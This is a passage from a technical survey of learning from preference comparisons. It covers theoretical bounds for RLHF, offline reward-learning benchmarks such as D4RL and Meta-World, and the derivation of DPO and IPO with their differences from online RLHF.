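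Online methods have the same weakness. The bound for the Preference-to-Reward interface contains $1/\alpha^2$, which is about 23,000 if the rewards of two runs can differ by 5 and nearly 500 million if they can differ by 10. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), all earlier guarantees for a leading family of online RLHF algorithms grew exponentially with the range of rewards, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. The paper disproves the conjecture with an algorithm that chooses comparisons more carefully. The range matters for language models because one answer is often so much better than another that nearly everyone prefers it.

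A developer with a fixed dataset can't choose new pairs, but may still be able to choose whether people judge whole runs or single actions. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes comparing single actions by their optimal advantage. Gaps in advantage tend to be much smaller than gaps between whole runs, because a good policy can usually recover from one mistake. A wrong turn in a hundred-step maze might add two steps, while whole runs could differ by dozens.

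### When every step must succeed

So far, a run's return has been the sum of its rewards. But some tasks succeed only if every step does, just as a proof is invalid if any line is false. Ren and Xie show that for such tasks, scores for whole runs can be almost useless.

Ren and Xie's example works like a combination lock. Each run has $H$ steps with two possible actions at each, and it scores 1 if all its actions are right and 0 otherwise. With 20 steps and random actions, about one run in a million succeeds. A failed run rules out only one of the million or so combinations. Ren and Xie prove that with up to $2^{H-2}$ runs, about 262,000 here, every method falls at least 1/8 short of the best policy's success rate in the worst case. If the data recorded success or failure at each step, a single run would reveal the whole combination, since a failed step means the other action was right. Comparing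 whole runs wouldn't help, because nearly every pair would consist of two failures.

Each action appears in half the runs, so step-by-step coverage is as good as in the earlier examples, but the score gives less information about the steps. Ren and Xie measure this with a coefficient that sums the squared differences between two reward functions over the steps, then divides by the squared difference between the scores they produce. For the 20-step lock, the coefficient is at least 524,288, because two combinations give different scores on only two runs out of a million. They prove that learning remains feasible under other rules for combining rewards if the rule meets certain conditions and both this coefficient and a related one are small.

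Real datasets are often easier to learn from than the lock. If the recorded policy got each step right 90% of the time, about 12% of its 20-step runs would succeed, and a learner could imitate those. The theorem is most relevant to tasks far beyond the recorded policy's ability.

The gap can be exponential even when the rewards are added up. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the reward depends on a weighted sum of $d$ features. An online learner that sees the reward at each step needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ runs, while one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in $d$. The learner in this example knows how the environment works, so the gap again comes from merging two rewards into one number.

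### What "no harder than rewards" assumes

The favourable results for comparisons depend on several conditions:

- People's choices depend on the sum of the rewards along each run, and the developer wants to maximise the same sum.
- The developer knows the link function, and its slope stays well above zero over the gaps that can occur.
- The true reward function is among the candidates. OPAC also needs a set of value functions rich enough to describe every policy it might consider, under every candidate reward.
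- An offline dataset covers the steps of a good policy and comes from a single policy that chooses actions by the current state alone.
- Answers are independent. The Preference-to-Reward interface averages many answers to the same question, and one person asked fifty times would not supply fifty independent answers.
- Computing time is free. Each OPAC update searches over all pairs of reward and value functions, which is impractical for large neural networks without approximation.

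"No harder" also has a narrow meaning in these papers. Wang and colleagues apply it only to the number of episodes and count the questions separately. Jia and colleagues allow any polynomial factor in $H$, and in a task with a hundred steps, even a single factor of $H$ means a hundred times as much data.

### Learning from the order alone

Some methods avoid the link function because they do not try to recover the sizes of rewards. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) trains policies online on multi-step tasks without a reward function or reward model. It runs eight trajectories from the same starting state and, at chosen moments, compares every pair that is still running by what happened from that moment on. An action's credit is the average result of its trajectory's comparisons, counting a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. For example, five wins and two losses give a credit of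 3/7, or about 0.43. Training then makes actions with higher credit more likely.

Two trajectories may be in very different states when they are compared, so a good action can lose because its trajectory was already behind. A second version of the method trains a critic on the same comparisons to predict the result from the two states alone, and subtracts that prediction from the credit. Yu proves that the subtraction doesn't change the average update, so its purpose is to reduce noise.

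Yu also proves that the basic update is, on average, the usual policy-gradient update, except that the win rate against the other running trajectories replaces the return from that moment on, and moments that few trajectories reach count for less. If the environment has no randomness, the best policy is stable under this update. With random outcomes, the method can favor an action that wins most comparisons but has a lower average reward. Suppose one action always gives 0 and another gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second action wins 90% of comparisons but is worth −1.1 on average. In a similar test with five actions, the method settled on an action with a lower average reward in all 20 runs. So did GRPO, a common algorithm that uses numerical scores but rescales them within each group.

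The main experiments use simulated control tasks, and a program generates the comparisons from true returns. The table gives average final scores over ten runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Comparisons with critic | GRPO with true returns | Reward model fitted to the same comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 1,622 | 2,371 |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,914 | 1,827 |
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 252 | 205 |
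| Acrobot | −128 | −86 | −129 | −208 |

No difference between comparisons and GRPO is statistically significant, but scores vary so much between runs that Yu could establish equivalence to within 10% only on LunarLander. Matching GRPO also doesn't mean that comparisons match the best use of rewards. PPO, a standard algorithm that also learns a value function from true rewards, reached 4,488 on HalfCheetah, about twice the best result from comparisons without a reward model.

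Comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10% of the basic method's labels and preserved 99% of its performance on HalfCheetah. Comparing each trajectory with one random opponent at every step used about 15% of the labels and preserved only 81%. Even the scheme with fewer labels needs more comparisons than people could make by hand, about a million for three million steps in groups of eight, with 28 pairs at every tenth step. Ranking all eight trajectories at once would reduce this to 37,500 rankings.

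Language models could do the judging instead. Yu gave two Gemini models written descriptions of lunar landings. The models picked the better of two landings about 65% of the time, but when they scored each landing from 0 to 10, the order was right only about 56% of the time. Yu then trained policies on one model's rankings, also requiring the craft to finish on the left half of the pad. In five runs, 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash finished on the left. But only 27% of all episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% when the comparisons were error-free. Early in training, nearly every pair consisted of two crashes, and the judge picked the better of two about equally bad crashes only 53% of the time.

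## How well do learned rewards replace true ones in offline control experiments?

The theory describes how the need for data grows, but it doesn't predict how well a learned reward will work on a particular robot. Researchers test this in simulators, where they know the true reward and can hide it. The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Take a dataset of recorded trajectories and remove the rewards.
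2. Select pairs of short segments and label the better one in each pair. Either a person watches the two clips, or a script adds up the hidden rewards.
3. Fit a reward model to the labels, usually with the Bradley–Terry model.
4. Use the reward model to assign a reward to every recorded step, then run an offline learning algorithm.
5. Run the same algorithm with the true rewards, and compare the two policies' true returns.

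Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that on many standard datasets, the algorithm does about as well with a reward that contains no information as with the true reward. So when a policy trained on a learned reward does about as well as one trained on the true reward, it doesn't follow that the learned reward is a good replacement.

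### Replacing every reward with a constant

Shin and colleagues tested 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of simulated control tasks. They replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. The table shows the scores for an algorithm called advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
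|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow ring, random | −42.5 | −42.9 | −44.3 | −166.2 |
| Flow merge, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
| Maze2D, small | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 670 | 402 | 561 | −286 |
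| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 | 18 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| Kitchen, complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen, partial | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

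Flow is a traffic-control task, and Maze2D requires moving a ball to a target. HalfCheetah is a running robot, Hopper is a hopping robot, and Kitchen is a robot arm among household objects. The rest of each robot dataset's name indicates whether the data was collected by a random policy, a half-trained ("medium") policy or a fully trained ("expert") one. "Replay" data comes from all of training up to the medium level.

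On four of the five Hopper datasets, the constant reward gave a higher score than the true one. On the medium HalfCheetah data, a policy trained with every reward set to zero scored 95% as high as one trained with the true reward. The true reward clearly mattered in the two mazes and in the Flow merge task. The maze data is one long recording of a ball travelling to randomly chosen places, so imitating it does not teach a policy to go to the target.

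Shin and colleagues conclude that the reward matters when the data is random or covers many tasks, but is unnecessary with expert data. Their AWR scores are weak evidence for the second claim, since AWR did badly on the expert HalfCheetah data with any reward. Better evidence comes from another algorithm, BEAR, which scored 11,329 on the same data with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward.

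Whether a dataset is a good test of a learned reward also depends on the algorithm. On the medium-replay HalfCheetah data, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, scored 5,603 with the true reward, 1,145 with a constant reward, and −512 with all rewards set to zero. That dataset is therefore a reasonable test with CQL but a poor one with AWR.

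### Why a wrong reward can work

For AWR, part of the explanation is in the formula. The algorithm imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to good results. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\frac{R-V(s)}{\beta}\Big)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V(s)$ is the typical return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how unequal the weights are. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are zero, every weight is 1, and AWR simply imitates the data.

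Even a constant reward can contain information if it isn't zero and recordings differ in length. Suppose every step earns 1, and two recordings continue from the same state, one for 20 more steps and the other for 10. With $V=15$ and $\beta=10$, the action from that state gets a weight of 1.65 in the longer recording and 0.61 in the shorter one. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so this reward trains the robot to stay upright. A constant of −1 would reverse the weights.

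Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) offer a more general explanation in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They found that offline algorithms can produce good policies from zero rewards, random rewards and even the true reward with its sign reversed. One cause is pessimism, which favours policies that stay in familiar situations for as long as possible, whatever the rewards. The other is a bias in the data, because people tend to record fairly competent behaviour. If every recording in a driving dataset shows a car staying on the road, a policy that avoids unfamiliar situations will stay on the road too.

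If this is right, the effect should weaken when competent behaviour is rare in the data. *OPRIDE* tested this on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Only 5% of the trajectories came from a noisy version of a competent policy, and the rest were mostly random actions. The table compares three uninformative or misleading rewards with two methods that learned from ten comparisons. One is OPRL, Shin and colleagues' method, with pairs chosen by disagreement.

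| Task | Zero | Random | Sign reversed | OPRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

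Reversing the sign now seriously hurts performance on several tasks, as expected. But OPRL did worse than a reward of zero on six of the seven tasks, so a reward learned from too few comparisons can be worse than none. The zero-reward scores call for some caution, because *OPRIDE* elsewhere reports a score of 1.2 for pure imitation on the push task. Training on zeros should come close to imitation, so the zero-reward score of 57.5 is hard to explain.

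The survival instinct also makes the sign of a learned reward important. Gao and colleagues found that performance on some walking and hopping tasks fell sharply unless they prevented the reward model from giving negative rewards. They suspect that negative rewards encourage the robot to end the episode by falling. The robot that never leaves the maze has the opposite problem. In both cases, the comparisons did not determine a constant added to the reward at each step, and here the developers had to supply that information themselves.

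### What a fair test needs

A fair experiment therefore needs a third run, with the same data and algorithm but an uninformative reward. The useful measure is then the share of the possible improvement that the learned reward achieves:

$$\frac{\text{learned}-\text{uninformative}}{\text{true}-\text{uninformative}}.$$

Shin and colleagues chose five datasets where they judged that the reward mattered enough for a useful test. A script labelled each pair by comparing true returns, so the preference labels contained no errors. In the next table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward. The second column gives the earlier results for constant rewards, converted to this scale.

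| Dataset | Better of the two constant rewards | Learned from random pairs | Learned from pairs chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, small | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Maze2D, medium | −11 | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Flow merge, random | −73 | 110.1 | 89.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 80 | 96.1 | 113.7 |
| Kitchen, complete | 75 | 79.6 | 105.0 |

In the mazes and the traffic task, the learned reward with chosen pairs achieved about nine tenths of the possible improvement. The mazes took only 10 and 15 comparisons, while HalfCheetah took 200. A constant reward alone achieves most of the even better scores on HalfCheetah and Kitchen. On the medium HalfCheetah data, which Shin and colleagues left out of this selection, the learned reward scored 103 and a constant reward scored 97.

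The advantage of chosen pairs is less certain than the table suggests, because each score averages only three runs. On the medium maze, the two methods score 90.6 and 91.4 when the average gives less weight to extreme runs.

Preference labels from an error-free script can work even though they reveal only which return is higher, because the theoretical failures involve gambles, and in most of these simulators an action has a predictable result. Training on comparisons of many different segments also teaches the reward model how to trade one feature against another.

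### Learning behaviour that nobody recorded

A score close to that of the true reward is less impressive if the desired behaviour is already in the data. Shin and colleagues therefore also tried to teach behaviour that the data didn't contain. In one task, a simulated robot had to circle an open maze counter-clockwise. The recordings showed it moving between random points on a five-by-three grid, and none contained a complete circle.

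One of the researchers compared clips, preferring those that circled the maze in the desired direction. The reward model learned to give high rewards to positions and velocities on that orbit. The offline algorithm could then join pieces from different recordings, such as a move along the bottom from one and a move up the side from another, and the resulting policy kept circling the maze. Because rewards add up over steps, the data only had to cover each part of the orbit.

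In a second task, a policy learned from 25 comparisons moved the ball in the medium maze to its target by a longer route that avoided a forbidden area. A third task used 1,000 random 200-step recordings of a cart with a pole attached. The pole was upright, with the cart in view, for an average of 23 steps in the recordings and 111 steps under the learned policy. The number of steps spent spinning the pole counter-clockwise rose from 72 to 190.

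These tasks show most clearly what preference data can add. Imitation alone could not have produced the orbit, and no reward for it existed, so the evidence is a plot of the robot's path rather than a score against a true reward.

### From ten labels to two thousand

*OPRIDE* reduces the number of comparisons by choosing more useful ones. It trains several candidate reward functions and estimates the return each predicts from the recorded states. It then selects for comparison the two segments whose estimated difference in value varies most between candidates. OPRL can use its comparisons to learn about rewards that no good policy would collect. When *OPRIDE* chose segments by reward instead of value, its score on the sweep task fell from 78.5 to 18.2.

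The method also discounts future rewards more heavily where its value estimates are most uncertain, which is a form of pessimism. With ten scripted comparisons, it averaged 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks, against 30.4 for OPRL. More comparisons helped on some tasks, such as the hammer task, where the score rose from 50.3 with 10 comparisons to 75.9 with 20, but only to 79.9 with 100. The main results compare the methods with each other but not with the true reward, so they don't show how close the best one comes to replacing it.

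Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) avoided D4RL for their main tests in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* because of the survival instinct. They used recordings from a policy that explored without any task, so imitating the recordings is unlikely to succeed. Their method first learns from these recordings how the environment works, then uses comparisons to specify the task.

The first stage learns two sets of features. $B(s,a)$ describes a state and action, and $F(s,a,z)$ describes what the policy for task $z$ will encounter afterwards. A task is a vector $z$ of at most a few hundred numbers. If the true rewards were available, $z$ would be the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the data, and the value of an action would be $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. Without them, the method looks for the $z$ that best explains the comparisons, by minimising

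$$-\log\sigma\big(z\cdot \bar B(h^+)-z\cdot \bar B(h^-)\big),$$

where $\bar B(h)$ is the average of $B$ over a segment. This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The comparisons now have to determine only the weights, because the first stage has already learned the features without labels. A final stage adjusts the features and the policy to the task.

The next table gives average scores over four tasks in each domain. The methods with true rewards had reward labels for 10,000 recorded steps. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 scripted comparisons between segments, also drawn from 10,000 steps.

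| Domain | Same features, true rewards | Best other method, true rewards | 2,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 386 | 626 | 645 |
| Walker | 720 | 689 | 699 |
| Quadruped | 562 | 619 | 826 |
| PointMass (a maze) | 399 | 671 | 501 |

Only the last column includes extra training on the task itself, so we can't conclude from it that comparisons are better than rewards. Without that training, and with longer segments, comparisons scored 533 on Walker and 663 on Quadruped, worse than true rewards in one domain and better in the other.

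Reducing the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the Quadruped score by only about 10%. Poor coverage was a bigger problem. The exploring policy rarely visited the bottom right room of the PointMass maze, and the method scored 51 out of a possible 1,000 when the target was there. The methods with true rewards also did badly there, scoring between 0 and 236.

*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports better results from preferences than from offline algorithms given the true reward. Its method trains a policy that can imitate many kinds of trajectory, then searches for the kind that people prefer. This comparison also calls for caution, because it changes the learning algorithm as well as the signal and so can't isolate the effect of using preferences. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on their exploratory PointMass data, it averaged 24, against 338 for OPRL.

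### Do labels from people work as well?

Most of these results use preference labels from scripts that know the true reward. In a small direct comparison with human labels, Shin and colleagues had six participants each label 100 pairs from the medium maze, then trained each policy on 15 of those labels. Policies averaged 120 with random pairs and 117 with chosen ones, compared with 135 for the true reward and 35 for all-zero rewards. On the earlier scale, the human-label scores are 83 and 81, similar to the script's 72 and 86. All six participants also succeeded in teaching the orbit.

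Gao and colleagues used human labels to judge a robot's gait, which is harder to judge than whether a ball is getting closer to a target. The table compares the true reward, a standard reward model and their method, which accounts for what happened after each action. All three used the same offline algorithm.

| Dataset | Human comparisons | True reward | Standard reward model | Gao and colleagues |
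|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 97.4 | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 107.4 | 86.3 | 104.0 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 82.2 | 69.5 | 64.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 111.7 | 90.8 | 108.9 |

On average, the standard reward model reached 78% of the score obtained with the true reward, and the newer method reached 90%. Some of the shortfall may come from the labelling instructions, which required labellers to mark down unstable landings and abnormal walking even when the robot travelled further. The simulator's reward depends mainly on speed, energy use and staying upright, so a policy could follow the labels well and still score lower. No run used an uninformative reward, which matters especially for Hopper, where a constant reward worked so well with AWR.

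The choice of method can matter far more than the labels. Several research groups have used the same 100 human comparisons per dataset for two datasets in which a simulated hand turns a pen. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, but the differences are large.

| Method | Pen, human data | Pen, cloned data |
|---|---|---|
| LiRE, a reward model fitted to ranked lists | 4.5 | 14.4 |
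| Standard reward model | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Imitating the preferred segments | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | 70.9 | 33.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 70.2 | 89.0 |
| DPPO, which trains the policy without a reward model | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| True reward, standard offline algorithm | 78.5 | 83.4 |

The standard reward model did worse than imitating the segments that people preferred. The best methods did almost as well as training on the true reward, but the reward may not matter much on these datasets. The human data consists of 25 expert demonstrations, and half of the cloned data comes from a policy that imitates them. Without a run in which every reward is set to zero, it isn't clear how much of the success is due to the preference labels.

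*OPRIDE* also tested human labels on five Atari games, with 15 people who each made 50 comparisons per game. It beat OPRL on all five, scoring 257 to 126 on Breakout and 17.8 to 9.6 on Pong, so its advantage holds with human labels as well as scripted ones. But the results don't include the true reward or an uninformative one for comparison, so they don't show how much of the true reward's benefit the human labels recovered.

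## Can a language model learn from comparisons without a reward model?

RLHF scores new answers with a second large network throughout training, which takes a lot of compute and often makes training unstable. DPO avoids this by training the policy directly on the comparisons, much as one would train an ordinary classifier. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the KL-penalised objective that RLHF already uses.

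### From a reward to a policy and back

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns maximising this into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big].$$

The formula given earlier for the best policy can be written with $Z(x)$ as the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

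$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so RLHF approaches it by trial and error.

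Rafailov and colleagues solve the same equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The table shows this check for the answers worth 0, 1 and 3, with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time. With these values, $\log Z$ is 2.07.

| Answer | Reward | Best policy | Log of best policy over reference | Adding $\log Z$ |
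|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.2% | −2.07 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 11.4% | −1.07 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 84.4% | 0.93 | 3 |

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a prediction of people's choices that contains only the policy and the reference policy. Training the policy to make the observed choices probable gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

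$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is known as the implicit reward.

### The loss for one pair

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer 20% of the time and the rejected one 40% of the time. Partway through training, the policy gives them 30% and 20% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards are $\ln 1.5=0.41$ and $\ln 0.5=-0.69$. The difference is 1.10, so the predicted probability that people choose the preferred answer is 75%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.75=0.29$. Before training, both implicit rewards were zero, the predicted probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

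Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the predicted probability of the wrong choice, which in this example has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. At $\beta=0.1$, the same shift in probabilities, which triples the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, predicts only a 53% preference instead of 75%. To predict 75%, the odds would have to grow to about 59,000 times their reference value.

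### When the two methods agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same solution under three conditions:

- The reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express exactly the same reward functions.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- The network can represent the policy that minimises the DPO loss.

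The result holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, since both methods would fit the same wrong model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the first condition can be met in principle. If the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability and $\beta$ is positive, an implicit reward can match any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. Real networks and training meet these conditions only roughly.

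### Preferences that are nearly unanimous

When one answer wins every comparison with another, its fitted advantage is infinite, so the best policy never gives the other answer, however large $\beta$ is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small samples make this common. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and the DPO loss will then push the other answer's probability towards zero.

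A reward model fitted exactly to the same labels would have the same problem. In practice, developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores finite and so keeps the KL penalty effective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection when it drops the reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats one from the source of the data, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence. A win probability can't exceed 1, so no answer can have an infinite advantage. The loss for one pair, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) writes it, is

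$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is $1/(2\tau)$ and rises if it widens further. The next table shows the fitted policies for a prompt with two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta=\tau=0.5$.

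| Labels favouring the first answer | DPO gives it | IPO gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 65% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 73% |

The two coefficients have different meanings, so the columns can't show which method is more cautious in general. But the last DPO figure would not fall below 100% for any $\beta$. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO also overfitted in a small synthetic experiment where IPO did not.

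IPO's fixed target can leave the policy giving the rejected answer more often than the preferred one. If the reference policy gives the rejected answer five times as often, IPO with $\tau=0.5$ stops when the ratio has fallen to 1.8. IPO has not done better than DPO on broader tests either. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with each method. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, the IPO models won 11.8% and 14.4% of comparisons and the DPO models won 15.1% and 18.2%.

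### Answers outside the dataset

The DPO loss depends on the policy's probabilities for two compared answers only through their ratio. If those probabilities fall from 60% and 40% to 6% and 4%, the loss stays the same. The other 90% can go to answers that nobody compared, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that DPO can fail even if its implicit rewards are nearly right in absolute terms, and they prove a similar result for IPO. Suppose $\beta=1$, the reference policy gives only two answers, and the best policy gives them 60% and 40% of the time. If both implicit rewards are too low by 0.1, DPO's policy gives them 54% and 36% of the time. The remaining 10% goes to a third answer that the reference policy never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the policy's value under the RLHF objective minus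 infinity.

RLHF avoids this because it computes the penalty on answers that the policy generates, so a drift towards strange answers raises the penalty. Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, since an unlimited score could outweigh any penalty. This assumption is reasonable because developers often clip or normalise scores. DPO's implicit rewards have no such limit, so the two methods no longer cover the same set of reward functions, which the equivalence theorem requires them to do.

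Both methods have a guarantee of the same form. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers, the loss relative to the best policy is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The coefficient $C$ is the largest density ratio between a policy and the reference policy, but the two methods need it for different policies:

- For DPO, it covers every possible policy. If the least likely answer has a reference probability of one in a million, $C$ is a million.
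- For RLHF, it covers only policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$.

RLHF's coverage coefficient is never larger than DPO's, but it can still grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty can't match full pessimism, which only requires the data to cover the best policy.

A partial remedy called HyPO adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on the policy's own answers, which need no labels or reward model. On the Reddit summaries, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its divergence from 69 to 49. It still fell short of published results for PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, so drift seems to explain only part of the difference.

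Moving probability to answers outside the dataset can also be useful. DPO often does this by making both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely. Suppose three answers contain no detail, some detail and full detail, and people compare only the first two and prefer the second. If the policy computes its probabilities from the amount of detail, making the second answer more likely than the first makes the third more likely still. From a third each, the shares might move to 9%, 25% and 67%. The preferred answer has become less likely, but the policy has improved if people do like full detail best. Song and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that DPO needs features shared between answers to extrapolate well. Without them, the probability can just as easily go to a bad answer.

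### Why would a reward model help?

Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In most later comparisons, methods that first fit a reward model and then train on new answers did better. Language-model researchers call these methods "online" because the policy keeps generating answers, even when the human comparisons are a fixed dataset.

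Swamy and colleagues find this advantage puzzling. A reward model is trained on the comparisons, so it can't add information about people's preferences. New answers from the policy don't add any either, because the same reward model labels them.

To check that the advantage of online training is real, the researchers used DPO for both the online and offline versions. The offline version was trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Both versions started from the same model and used the same settings, and the reward model was trained only on the comparisons used for offline DPO. GPT-4o judged the results. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap hardly changed with the number of comparisons. An online round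 also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues then examined five explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Their response |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are valuable in themselves | The reward model invents the labels, so the answers add no information about people |
| Offline training fails to stay close to the reference policy | Both versions used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained |
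| Extra answers make the best policy easier to find | Adding prompts nearly tripled the online data but barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | An online round still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

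They accept that some of these factors may contribute. Song and colleagues give the second factor as their explanation, and HyPO's results suggest that it matters.

#### Checking can be simpler than writing

Their explanation is that judging an output is often simpler than producing a good one. Recognising a successful run through a maze only requires knowing where the exit is and that walls are forbidden, while a robot completing the maze must know which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a reward model will need fewer comparisons than a policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best under some simple reward function, whereas DPO searches all policies.

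DPO still has to solve the harder problem, even though it treats the policy as a reward model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its score for each token reflects how good the finished answers that begin that way are likely to be, so learning those scores amounts to learning how to write.

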